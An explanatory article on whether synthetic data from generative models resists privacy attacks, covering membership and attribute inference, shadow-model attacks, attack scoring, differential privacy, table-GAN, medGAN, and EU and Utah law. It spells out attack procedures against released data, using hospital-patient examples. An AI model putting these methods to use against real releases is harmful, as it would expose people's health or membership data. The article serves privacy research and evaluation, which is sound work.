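# Do generative models resist privacy attacks better than discriminative ones?

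## Generative and discriminative models, and how their privacy is attacked

Hospitals, banks and census offices hold records that researchers would like to study and that the people in them would mostly like to keep private. Deleting the names is not enough to protect those people. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and compared it with a file of state employees' health records from which an agency had removed names, addresses and social security numbers. She identified the governor, William Weld, from his sex, zip code and date of birth alone, and sent his medical records to his office. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) puts the cost of the attack at $20.

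Machine learning gives the holder of such a file two other options. The holder can train a model that answers questions about new cases, such as which diagnosis is likely, and let outsiders use it. Or the holder can train a model that produces artificial records, and release those records (synthetic data) in place of the real ones. Both options withhold the original file, but outsiders may still be able to infer information about the people in it from what they receive.

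### Two kinds of model

Suppose the file is this table of eight hospital patients.

| Patient | Age | Smoker | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60s | yes | lung disease |
| 2 | 60s | yes | lung disease |
| 3 | 60s | yes | heart disease |
| 4 | 60s | no | heart disease |
| 5 | 30s | no | fracture |
| 6 | 30s | no | fracture |
| 7 | 30s | yes | fracture |
| 8 | 90s | no | malaria |

A discriminative model predicts a label y from an input x. Here, x could be a patient's age and smoking habit, and y the diagnosis. The model then estimates p(y|x), the probability of each diagnosis given that age and smoking habit. Of the three smokers in their 60s, two have lung disease, so p(lung disease | 60s, smoker) is 2/3. This probability doesn't depend on how common such smokers are.

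A generative model, or generator, learns the distribution of its training data and samples new records from it. It estimates p(x, y), the probability of a whole row, or p(x) if no column serves as the label. Smokers in their 60s make up 3/8 of the table and 2/3 of them have lung disease, so the probability of the full row is 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4. A generator that had learned the table well would produce that row about one time in four. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership attacks on generators, distinguishes generative from discriminative models in the same way.

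A generator that stored the exact frequency of every row would protect nobody, since it could only output the eight patients it started from. Practical generators approximate those frequencies. The crudest kind draws each column independently, which gives the lung-disease row a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 and occasionally produces a smoker in their 30s with malaria, a patient who isn't in the real data. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) point out in *Synthetic Data* that every generator keeps some features of the real data and loses others. With neural networks, nobody chooses those features in advance.

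Five families of generator come up again and again:

- A Bayesian network breaks the distribution of whole rows into a product of smaller conditional distributions. It might draw age first, then smoking given age, then diagnosis given smoking. The lung-disease row then gets 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/16, much nearer the true 1/4.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. One turns random noise into records, the other (the discriminator) tries to tell those records from real ones, and each improves against the other. The discriminator is itself a discriminative model, and it works on the real training records directly.
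- A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each record into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the record from them. Training keeps those numbers close to a simple distribution such as a bell curve, so that anyone can later draw fresh numbers from the curve and decode them into new records.
- A diffusion model learns to undo damage. Training adds noise to real records in small steps (or, for text, blanks out characters) while a network learns to predict the cleaner version. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.
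- A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes text by choosing one token after another. It can generate tables too, if someone first writes out the rows as text.

### What an attacker can try to learn

Membership inference means deciding whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker usually has the record already, so the harm comes from what being in the dataset reveals about the person. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) observes that if a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, for example to work out dosages, then learning that someone's record was used reveals that the person has the disease. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a face generator trained on a database of criminals. Membership inference was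 used before it was applied to machine learning. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes how a statistical technique for finding one person's DNA in a forensic mixture also worked on genome studies. It could rule an individual in or out of a group of patients with a disease using only the published frequencies of gene variants in that group.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses it with the release to guess an unknown value. For example, someone who knows that patient 8 is over 90 and does not smoke would try to infer the diagnosis, "malaria". But the attacker might guess correctly even if that patient were not in the data, because any useful model of the population improves guesses about everybody. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, therefore measure only how much better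 the attacker does on people in the training data than on people from the general population.

Extraction means recovering whole training records from a model or its output. The attacker does not need to know anything about the victim beforehand, and may recover a full medical history or a name with a telephone number.

Most of the research measures membership inference, partly because it is the simplest of these attacks to run and partly because the others rely on it. An attacker attempting extraction can generate many candidate records and use a membership test to separate the real ones from the invented ones. Yeom and colleagues also prove that an attacker with an advantage at attribute inference, as they define it, can gain one at membership inference. They did not prove the converse. So a model that resists every membership attack also resists their kind of attribute inference, but a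 model that is vulnerable to membership inference does not necessarily leak anything more.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) mentions two ordinary ways to get them: a data breach, and a company putting a compressed model on customers' phones. With black-box access, the attacker can query the model but cannot see its parameters. A classifier typically returns a probability for each label, while a generator typically returns new records with no such score, which is why Hayes and colleagues expected generators to be harder to attack. With synthetic-data-only access, the attacker sees one released synthetic dataset and cannot query the model at all.

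Researchers disagree about which of these is the realistic case for synthetic data. *Finding Connections* (2026) treats synthetic-data-only access as the closest match to practice, because a data holder typically publishes a file and keeps the generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, say this describes the industry between about 2018 and 2022, when firms made one synthetic dataset and discarded the model. Newer products let customers query the generator, request particular kinds of record and draw as many datasets as they like. Both descriptions can be true, since a statistics office might post a file while a vendor sells access to a model.

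Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access, which can mislead anyone comparing results. *MIA-EPT* (2025) uses the term for an attacker who sees only the synthetic data. In Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues' *TAPAS* (2022), a toolbox for testing generators, it means that the attacker knows the generator's algorithm and can run it on any dataset. Access to only the synthetic data is often called "no-box".

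An attacker's background knowledge is separate from their access. An attacker who sees only a synthetic file may still have a sample of similar real records or know which software produced the file. The standard attack requires both.

### Shadow models

The attacker's basic difficulty is not knowing what membership looks like. Shokri and colleagues solved it for classifiers by having the attacker train copies of the target model, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. For each copy the attacker knows exactly which records went in. Stadler and colleagues adapted the method to generators. Against the hospital's synthetic data, with patient 8 as the target, it runs as follows:

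1. Collect a reference set of real records from the same population, for instance from another hospital.
2. Draw several training sets from it, each as large as the hospital's own and none containing patient 8. Train a generator on each, using the hospital's algorithm, sample synthetic datasets from it and label them "out".
3. Add patient 8 to each of those training sets, train and sample again, and label the results "in".
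4. Reduce every synthetic dataset to a short list of features, such as column averages, counts of each value or correlations between columns.
5. Train a classifier to tell "in" from "out" by those features.
6. Compute the same features for the dataset that the hospital released, and let the classifier decide.

In their first experiments, Stadler and colleagues used 10 shadow models, a reference set of 10,000 records, and real and synthetic tables of 1,000 rows each. The fourth step matters because the attacker has only one dataset, and one person has little effect on any part of it. Patient 8's record is an outlier, meaning that few records in the population resemble it, so its effect may well be visible. For example, malaria might appear in the "in" datasets and hardly ever in the "out" ones. Patient 5 has much less effect because patient 6's record is identical.

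The original version for classifiers takes less computation. The attacker feeds each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of records it was not trained on, collects the predicted probabilities, labels them "in" or "out", and trains the attack classifier on all of them. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models depending on the dataset, and one set served for every target. However, Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, note that a single decision rule for many targets measures only the average record's risk. To measure the risk to one person, the attacker has to keep that person's record fixed across all the shadow models.

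How seriously to take these attacks depends partly on whether a real attacker could know the algorithm. Houssiau and colleagues defend assuming that the attacker does as good security practice, since a system should stay safe even when outsiders know how it works. Hafner and Sun find the assumption plausible for an online prediction service, where the attacker can train copies on the same service, but less plausible for a published synthetic file, whose readers may not know how the publisher made it. For a data holder deciding whether to publish, the cautious assumption seems better, because algorithms are hard to keep secret and a published file cannot be recalled.

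### Scoring an attack

Suppose an attacker tests 100 people who were in the hospital's training data (members) and 100 who were not (non-members). A broad attack labels 60 of the members and 40 of the non-members as members. Its true positive rate, the share of members it labels as members, is 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-members it labels as members, is 40%. A narrow attack labels only 20 people as members, all correctly.

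| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Advantage | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Stadler and colleagues report the "privacy gain" of releasing synthetic data instead of the real file. For membership inference, this gain is 1 minus the advantage.

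AUC takes a little more explaining. Most attacks give each person a score, and the attacker chooses how high a score must be to count as "member". Lowering that threshold catches more members and also more non-members. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and AUC is the area under it: 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. (The two attacks here give plain yes-or-no answers, so each curve is just two straight lines through one point.)

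The two attacks score the same on all three averages, but one is much more useful to someone who wants to harm a patient. In the test, the broad attack yields a list of 100 names, 40 of them wrong. It does far worse outside the test, where non-members greatly outnumber members. If the 100 patients live in a town of 10,000, the broad attack picks out 60 patients along with 3,960 other people, so a name on the list has a 1.5% chance of being right. The narrow attack picks out 20 patients and about 10 other people, even if its actual false positive rate is 0.1%.

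For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They tested a simple, well-known attack that guesses "member" whenever a model's error on a record is small. The attack reached 60% accuracy against an image classifier, but it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 1% of images it ranked most likely to be members, 48% were members, slightly worse than random guessing. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the low-false-positive measure as the convention in recent work and reports AUC only as a supplement.

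The measure requires large tests. Finding no false alarms among 100 non-members is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 3%, which would mean about 300 wrong names in the town of 10,000. The choice of whom to average over also matters. Stadler and colleagues repeat the whole experiment for each target, sometimes with the person's record in the training data and sometimes without, so that someone like patient 8 gets a separate score.

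### Overfitting and memorization

Membership attacks work because models tend to behave differently on records from their training data. The most common cause is overfitting, which means that a model performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. For example, Shokri and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicted the main procedure in Texas hospital stays. It was right for 66% of the stays in its training data and 51% of other stays.

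Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. To show that it is not necessary, they built a training algorithm deliberately designed to leak membership. Its models generalise almost as well as normal ones, yet reveal membership exactly. This shows only that leakage without much overfitting is possible, but *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that researchers have found language models memorizing text without overfitting in ordinary practice. A data holder therefore cannot infer safety from a small gap between training and test performance.

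A model memorizes when it stores details specific to individual training records. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorization from generalization, which is what the model has learned about the process behind the data, and measures memorization in bits. The better a model predicts a record, the shorter the code needed to write the record down. Suppose a reference model of the general population gives patient 8's row a probability of 1 in 1,024, which corresponds to a 10-bit code. If the hospital's generator gives the same row a probability of 1 in 4, the code shrinks to 2 bits, so the generator holds 8 bits of information specific to that patient.

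By this definition, memorization is a property of the model, while extraction concerns what someone can get out of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. Researchers mostly study memorization through extraction. A common test gives a language model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Morris and colleagues object that output alone is weak evidence of memorization, because a user can get a language model to print almost any string, and a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum. This objection is weaker for a long string of arbitrary digits than for a common phrase.

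In some generators, overfitting and copying begin together. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) followed a diffusion model for text through its training. At first, the model's error fell on both training text and new text. Then its error on new text rose sharply, and at that point it began to copy its training text. Stopping training early would have prevented the copying in this case, but it doesn't help with models that memorize without overfitting.

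### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a release is unsafe. They cannot show that it is safe, because a better attack may come along. Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end, with a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the distribution of what is released. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

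for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs. Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's record. In some versions of the definition one dataset has an extra record, in others one record takes different values. M is the whole route from the data to the release, for instance training a generator, and Pr is the probability over the random choices made along the way. S can be any event an attacker might look for, such as "the release contains a malaria case". The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, sets how far the two probabilities may drift apart, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

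With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If a malaria case would appear in the release 10% of the time without patient 8's record, it could appear at most about 11% of the time, plus δ, with the record included. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the inequality would let the 10% rise to 100%, so "differentially private" means little without a value for ε.

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of taking part in a study, but not from the consequences of its general findings. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but the premium would have risen even if that smoker had not taken part.

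Further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee, provided it does not use the original data again. If a generator's training satisfies differential privacy, the holder can therefore publish the parameters or sample a million synthetic records, and the same ε and δ apply. Training again on the real table uses up more of the privacy budget. All of this is also true of a classifier, since the definition does not depend on the kind of model. A generator trained without the guarantee does not gain it by producing new records.

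## The view that generating new records protects people

Many people who build and use generators think synthetic records protect the people in the training data even without differential privacy. Their argument starts with the failures of ordinary anonymized tables.

### The argument from one-to-one correspondence

An anonymized table is the real table with some of its cells changed. A widely used technique, k-anonymity, coarsens or removes columns such as age and postcode until every row matches at least k − 1 others in those columns. The hospital could publish its eight rows with age cut to "under 60" or "60 and over" and the smoking column removed. Each row would then share its age group with at least two others, which satisfies k-anonymity with k = 3. But the file would still have one row per patient, each with a real diagnosis. Someone who knows that patient 8 had just come back from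 the tropics could pick out the malaria row. Someone who knows only that patient 7 is in their 30s could learn that patient's diagnosis without picking out a row, because all three patients under 60 had fractures.

A generator breaks the link between rows and patients. As its defenders see it, the argument runs like this:

1. To re-identify someone is to match a released row to the person it came from.
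2. This works on an anonymized table because the publisher made each released row by editing one real row.
3. A generator keeps only a summary of the whole distribution, such as how often each diagnosis occurs at each age.
4. It draws every synthetic row at random from that summary, so no row comes from any one person.
5. An attacker who matches a synthetic row to a real person has therefore found a coincidence.

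Some synthetic rows will exactly match real patients. For example, a non-smoker in their 30s with a fracture should appear often because such patients are common. Defenders of this view can reply that any accurate model would produce that row, even if one of those patients had gone to a different hospital. The attacker can't tell which matches are coincidences, and a synthetic file lacks the confidence scores that a classifier gives with its answers. Some formal results also support the idea that random sampling itself hides individuals.

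### table-GAN

Park, Mohammadi and colleagues made one of the strongest statements of this view in *Data Synthesis based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They built table-GAN, a GAN that generates tables containing both numbers and categories. They wrote that "re-identification attacks are impossible" because the generated records have no one-to-one relationship with real ones. They added that all the attribute values are fake and so safe from disclosure, and that owners can share the generated tables with partners without worrying about leaks.

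Park and colleagues add a third network to the usual two, a classifier that learns from the real table which labels go with which values. It steers the generator away from records such as a man with uterine cancer. They also fold each row into a small square grid (24 values and a zero make a 5 × 5 grid), which lets them reuse a network design from image generation.

The privacy control is part of the generator's training objective. Just before the discriminator decides whether a record is real, it has reduced the record to a long list of numbers, called features. Park and colleagues compare these features across real and synthetic records. L_mean is the distance between the two sets of averages, L_sd is the distance between the two sets of standard deviations, and the generator pays a penalty of

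max(0, L_mean − δ_mean) + max(0, L_sd − δ_sd)

This is a hinge loss, which stays at zero until a gap exceeds its threshold δ. With both thresholds at 0, the "low-privacy" setting, any difference adds to the loss, so the generator learns to imitate the real table as closely as it can. With both at 0.2, the "high-privacy" setting, small differences add nothing, so there is less pressure on the generator to remove them. Park and colleagues explain that if the synthetic records are too good, attackers can "easily infer about its original table". They suggest giving worse data to untrusted partners.

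That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that owners can share the tables without worry. If synthetic records had no connection to individuals, their quality would make no difference to privacy. The hinge loss doesn't guarantee privacy either. It compares averages over many records, and one person's record barely changes an average, so the generator could satisfy the penalty and still reproduce someone like patient 8.

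Park and colleagues tested table-GAN on four datasets, ranging from 9,813 health records to a million airline tickets. Standard measures of re-identification risk assume a correspondence between real and released rows, so the team instead measured the distance from each real record to the closest released one, after putting all columns on the same scale. On a payroll table of Los Angeles city employees, the average distance was 0.96 for table-GAN at low privacy and 1.48 at high privacy. It was 0.68 for the best table from ARX, an anonymization tool, and 0.07 for the best from sdcMicro, which perturbs values. When only the sensitive columns were compared, the distance for ARX was 0 on all four datasets, because ARX leaves those columns unchanged.

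These distances are decent evidence that table-GAN wasn't copying its training data wholesale, but weaker evidence of privacy in general, because a generator can also score well by producing poor data. On the health data, an image GAN that Park and colleagues had dismissed for its poor synthetic tables scored 2.85, better than table-GAN at either setting.

They also ran a membership attack, adapted from the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. The attacker knows table-GAN's design and can draw as many synthetic tables as they like, but has no access to the target's discriminator. The attack has four steps:

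1. Train shadow table-GANs on the target's synthetic tables.
2. Feed each shadow's training records to its own discriminator, and label the scores "in".
3. Feed it real records that the target did not train on, and label those scores "out".
4. Train attack classifiers on the labelled scores.

Park and colleagues then tried the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. They report AUC and the F-1 score, which combines the share of claimed members who are members (precision) with the share of members found. At low privacy, both went as high as 0.64. At high privacy, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.50 on every dataset, no better than guessing. On the Adult census table, F-1 fell from 0.51 to 0.19, which they take to mean that the attack failed.

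The F-1 scores show very little, because an attacker who called everybody a member would score 0.67 on such a test, higher than any reported result. The AUC is more informative, and it shows this attack failing at high privacy. But the attack is flawed because its "in" examples are all synthetic records and its "out" examples are all real ones. The attack classifiers may therefore learn to tell fake records from real ones, which doesn't help when every record under attack is real. A later, different attack recovered part of table-GAN's training data from its synthetic records.

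### medGAN

A year before table-GAN, Choi, Biswal and colleagues (2017) made the same argument more cautiously in *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their model, medGAN, generates patient records as lists of medical codes. A GAN produces a compressed record, and an autoencoder's decoder turns it into codes. They noted that de-identified records often map one-to-one to the originals, while medGAN's records have no explicit mapping of this kind. They wrote that this intuitively suggests better privacy, but they also tested it.

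The data came from MIMIC-III, a public dataset of 46,520 intensive-care patients. There were 1,071 possible codes, and each patient had about 11. The training data included four fifths of the patients.

The first test was for attribute inference. Choi and colleagues picked about 370 training patients and told the attacker whether a few randomly chosen codes were present in each patient's record. The attacker then predicted the remaining codes by a vote among the most similar synthetic records. An attacker who knew 8 to 16 of the 1,071 values found less than 10% of the patient's other codes, and fewer than 20% of the codes they guessed were right. In a second run, the attacker knew 16 values and the size of the synthetic dataset varied. Size made little difference, and the best attack found less than 25% of the other codes. Choi and colleagues did not run the same attack on patients outside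 the training data, so we can't tell from this test how much of the attacker's success came from the patients' own records.

In the membership test, the attacker had complete records, half from the training data and half from outside it. The attacker labeled a record a member of the training data if it differed from some synthetic record in few enough codes. When it required an exact match, the attack found about 10% of the members. But precision was mostly around 50%, so patients outside the training data had exact matches about as often. Most of these matches therefore seem to have been coincidences, which is good evidence for the fifth step of the argument. Patients with only one or two codes probably account for many of the matches.

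Precision rose to about 80% when the attacker tried fewer than 100 patients. This may be noise, though Choi and colleagues take it as a real weakness. The attack treats each record separately, so its precision shouldn't depend on how many records the attacker tries. And if it finds 10% of fewer than 100 members, the 80% is calculated from at most about a dozen claims of membership.

### Three claims that often travel together

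People who say that synthetic data is private may mean that nobody can link a synthetic row to a real person, that nobody can infer who was in the training data, or that nobody can infer an unknown fact about someone in that data. The one-to-one argument supports only the claim about linking, and only under an extra condition.

The third step holds only if the summary is too coarse to contain individual rows. A list of exact row frequencies is also a summary, but a generator that draws from it only repeats real patients' records. Whether the summary is coarse enough depends on the particular trained generator, so someone has to check each one.

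Suppose the hospital does use a coarse generator, one that draws each column independently. One of the eight patients had malaria, so about 125 of 1,000 synthetic patients will have it. About 117 of those differ from patient 8 in age or smoking habit, and the rest match only by chance. But without patient 8's record, the file would contain no malaria, so anyone who knows that malaria is otherwise unheard of at this hospital can infer, without matching any row to a person, that patient 8 was in the data.

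Attribute inference can work the same way. A slightly better generator might draw age first and then a diagnosis given age. Patient 8, the only real patient in their 90s, had malaria, so every synthetic patient in their 90s will have it too. A neighbour who knows that patient 8 is over 90 and was treated there can learn the diagnosis from the synthetic file.

Park and colleagues conflate two of the claims when they infer that attributes are safe from disclosure because the values are fake. They do treat membership as a separate question, and concede that preventing re-identification is useless if membership attacks succeed. The case that table-GAN and medGAN protect membership and attributes therefore rests on their experiments, which measured the risk to the average record rather than to someone like patient 8.

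### Who relies on the view now

Companies that sell synthetic data still argue that generating new records protects people. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, reviewed the public claims of seven vendors. MOSTLY AI, for example, promises "no one-to-one relation between original and synthetic data". It also cites two security certifications, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company handles data, not what its synthetic records reveal. Tonic.ai offers differential privacy but leaves it off by default. DataCebo goes beyond generation alone by offering differential privacy with an adjustable ε and a tool for measuring it. Zhao and colleagues are critics of the industry, but these are the companies' own descriptions.

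They also think that machine-learning researchers have accepted this view. They searched about 18,000 papers from three major conferences in 2024 and 2025 for words about synthetic data and privacy. At one of these conferences, ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data backed up their privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. The search was crude, so this result is suggestive at best. It counted any word beginning with "anonym" as a privacy claim, and it counted "epsilon", which is common throughout machine learning, as a formal guarantee.

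Health-data researchers tend to hold a more moderate version. SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, interviewed two researchers from the risk-assurance company DNV for *Navigating the Grey Zone* (2026). Vibeke Binz Vallevik, one of the two, said that synthetic data can "very often" count as anonymous, depending on how the publisher generated it and who has access to other information. She accepts that some risk always remains, but both researchers think the data only has to be "anonymous enough". They would judge the risk by what an attacker could realistically obtain, how much the attacker would gain, and how much effort the attack would take.

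### The legal status of synthetic data

Utah has written something close to the strong view into law. In 2024, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, an act on artificial intelligence, amended the state's consumer privacy law. Utah Code's *Definitions* now provide that deidentified data "includes synthetic data" and that personal data does not include deidentified data. For other deidentified data, the holder must take reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract to do the same. The clause on synthetic data does not repeat these conditions.

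The statute defines synthetic data as data that algorithms or statistical models have generated and that "does not contain personal data", so a file with copied patient records might not qualify. But this safeguard is circular, because the statute exempts synthetic data from the definition of personal data only if it contains none, and the definitions include no test for whether it does. An amended version of the section replaces this one on 1 January 2027.

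EU regulators want a case-by-case assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anonymous data is exempt and personal data is not. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft test in the *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data passes if it meets three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
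- No Linkage: nobody can connect its records with other data about the same people.
- No Inference: nobody can use it to infer something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge of the population would not reveal.

Failing one of these leads to further analysis and doesn't settle the matter.

The one-to-one argument mostly concerns the first two criteria. The EDPB names synthetic data under the third, where it also lists membership inference. In its example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex's data went into it, and so learns that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

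The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's record by comparing two releases, one made with the record and one without. Shadow-model attacks use the same comparison. If the hospital leaves out patient 8, the synthetic patients in their 90s disappear, and so does the inference about malaria. If it leaves out patient 7, the remaining patients in their 30s all still have fractures, so the inference about fractures describes the population.

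The risk need not be zero under this test, but it must be insignificant for every person in the data. A dataset that protects everyone except patient 8 counts as containing personal data, unless the holder treats that part separately. The EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to demonstrate and can change. This conflicts with the DNV researchers' approach, which includes motivation as one of three factors. However, the EDPB allows weighing the value of the data against the cost of an attack.

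The EDPB's text is a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but had yet to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data, on which the EDPB's test depends.

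## The view that synthetic data leaks as other releases do

Critics of synthetic data can accept most of the one-to-one argument, but they object that an attacker doesn't need a match. Each person's record helps shape the distribution the generator learns, and the attacker looks for that influence in the file as a whole.

### The argument from influence

The argument applies to anything that a data holder computes from personal records and then publishes:

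1. A useful release depends on the records behind it.
2. For at least some people, adding or removing their record therefore changes how likely some outputs are.
3. An attacker who can estimate those probabilities with and without the record can check which version fits the actual release better.
4. This check never matches a row to a person, so breaking the link between rows and people does not prevent it.

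Published genome statistics show this most clearly, because they leak information even though they contain no rows. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* (2021) presents an attack that uses only summary statistics, such as the frequency of each genetic variant in a database, to infer whether the database contains a particular haplotype, a sequence of closely linked variants. Confidence is highest for haplotypes that are rare in the general population, and the attacker doesn't need anyone's full genome. A synthetic table has to reproduce many such statistics, at least roughly, to be useful to researchers.

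The argument shows that synthetic data can leak, but only experiments can show how much it leaks. One record in a million might change the distribution too little for anyone to notice, and random sampling makes the change even harder to detect. Stadler and colleagues, the best-known critics, concede that a generator is a much harder target than a classifier.

### The membership game

In the 2022 version of their paper, Stadler and colleagues measure leakage with a game between an attacker and a data holder:

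1. The attacker picks a target record, say patient 8's.
2. The holder draws n − 1 other records at random from the population.
3. The holder tosses a coin. On heads, the holder adds the target to the table. On tails, the holder adds another random record, so the table has n rows either way.
4. The holder trains a generator on the table and samples m synthetic rows from it.
5. A second coin toss decides whether the attacker receives the real table or the synthetic one. The attacker is told which it is.
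6. The attacker guesses whether the target was in the real table.

The privacy gain (PG) for that person is the advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) that the attacker loses when the holder publishes synthetic data S in place of the real data R:

PG = Adv(R) − Adv(S) = 1 − Adv(S)

Adv(R) is 1 because an attacker with the real table can see whether patient 8 is in it. Suppose an attacker with synthetic data answers "in" in 80% of the rounds with patient 8 and 10% of the rounds without. The advantage is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the privacy gain is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A gain of 0 would mean that the synthetic file exposes patient 8's presence as fully as the real one does, and a gain of 1 would mean that the attacker does no better than random guessing.

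To make the guess, the attacker uses the shadow-model method, with a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) as the attack classifier. Stadler and colleagues tried the attack on five generators:

- IndHist draws each column independently.
- BayNet is a Bayesian network.
- CTGAN is a GAN designed for tables that mix numbers and categories.
- PrivBay is BayNet with differential privacy.
- PATEGAN is a GAN with differential privacy.

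The attack classifier worked from one of three summaries of the synthetic data. The "naive" summary gives the mean, median and variance of each numerical column. For each other column, it gives the number of categories and the most and least common ones. The "histogram" summary counts how often each value or range of values occurs. The "correlation" summary records how strongly each pair of columns is related. An attack can succeed only if the target's record affects something in the summary and the generator reproduces that effect in the synthetic data.

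### Results for outliers and typical records

The experiments used 50,000 Texas hospital stays with 18 columns, and the Adult census table, which has 45,222 people and 15 columns. From each, Stadler and colleagues took five random records and five outliers that they chose by hand. The outliers had either a rare category or a number beyond the column's 95% quantile. In the Texas data, for example, they included patients with very high hospital charges and patients with an unusually high risk of dying. These are some of the results for the three generators without differential privacy:

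| Targets | Generator | Summary used | Privacy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records, both datasets | All three | All three | About 1 |
| Three of the five Texas outliers | CTGAN | Naive | Below 0.3 |
| The same three outliers | IndHist | Naive | At most 0.77 |
| Most exposed Adult outlier | IndHist | Naive | 0.64 |
| Most exposed Adult outlier | IndHist | Correlation | Below 0.32 |

The random records were almost perfectly protected. This is a strong point in favour of synthetic data, since publishing the real table would have given all of those people a gain of 0. But CTGAN gave one outlier a gain of less than 0.005, which means the attacker guessed correctly in more than 99.7% of rounds.

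IndHist draws columns independently, so its output should contain no real correlations, yet the correlation summary gave the better attack on the Adult data. Stadler and colleagues take this as evidence that a generator can preserve features its designer did not intend it to preserve. A simpler explanation may be that the attack is only detecting whether a rare category appears, since the summary has an entry for every category and a category that never occurs has no correlations. In either case, the data holder could not have predicted the risk from the generator's design. The person most at risk also changed with the summary, so a holder who tested only the naive attack would have misidentified that person.

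The experiment shows that a good average can hide a very bad result for someone. It does not show how many people are this exposed, since it used too few records, only five per dataset, and these were hand-picked because they looked vulnerable.

### Why outliers stand out

The table of eight patients shows why rarity matters. Suppose the hospital draws each column independently and publishes eight synthetic rows. If patient 8 is in the real table, each synthetic row has a 1/8 chance of a malaria diagnosis. The chance that at least one of the eight has it is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. If a patient without malaria takes patient 8's place, malaria never appears. An attacker who guesses "in" whenever the file contains malaria has an advantage of 0.66.

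Patient 5 is one of three patients with a fracture. If someone with lung disease takes this patient's place, the share of fractures falls from 3/8 to 2/8. The attacker's best rule based on counting fractures is to guess "in" if the synthetic file has three or more. The file has that many 63% of the time with patient 5 in the table and 32% of the time without, so in a table this small the attacker has an advantage of 0.31 even when the patient's diagnosis is common.

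A bigger table hides patient 5 but not patient 8. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, 375 of them with fractures, patient 8 is still the only malaria case, and the hospital publishes 1,000 synthetic rows. Removing patient 5 lowers the expected number of fractures from 375 to 374, while chance alone typically moves the number by about 15 either way. Removing patient 8 lowers the expected number of malaria cases from one to zero.

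| Real and synthetic rows | Advantage on patient 8 | Advantage on patient 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Patient 5 is hard to single out because other patients have similar records, and a larger table would contain more of them. Patient 8 lacks this protection as the only malaria case. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows there is no other malaria case, and this assumption is the main point of dispute about the experiments.

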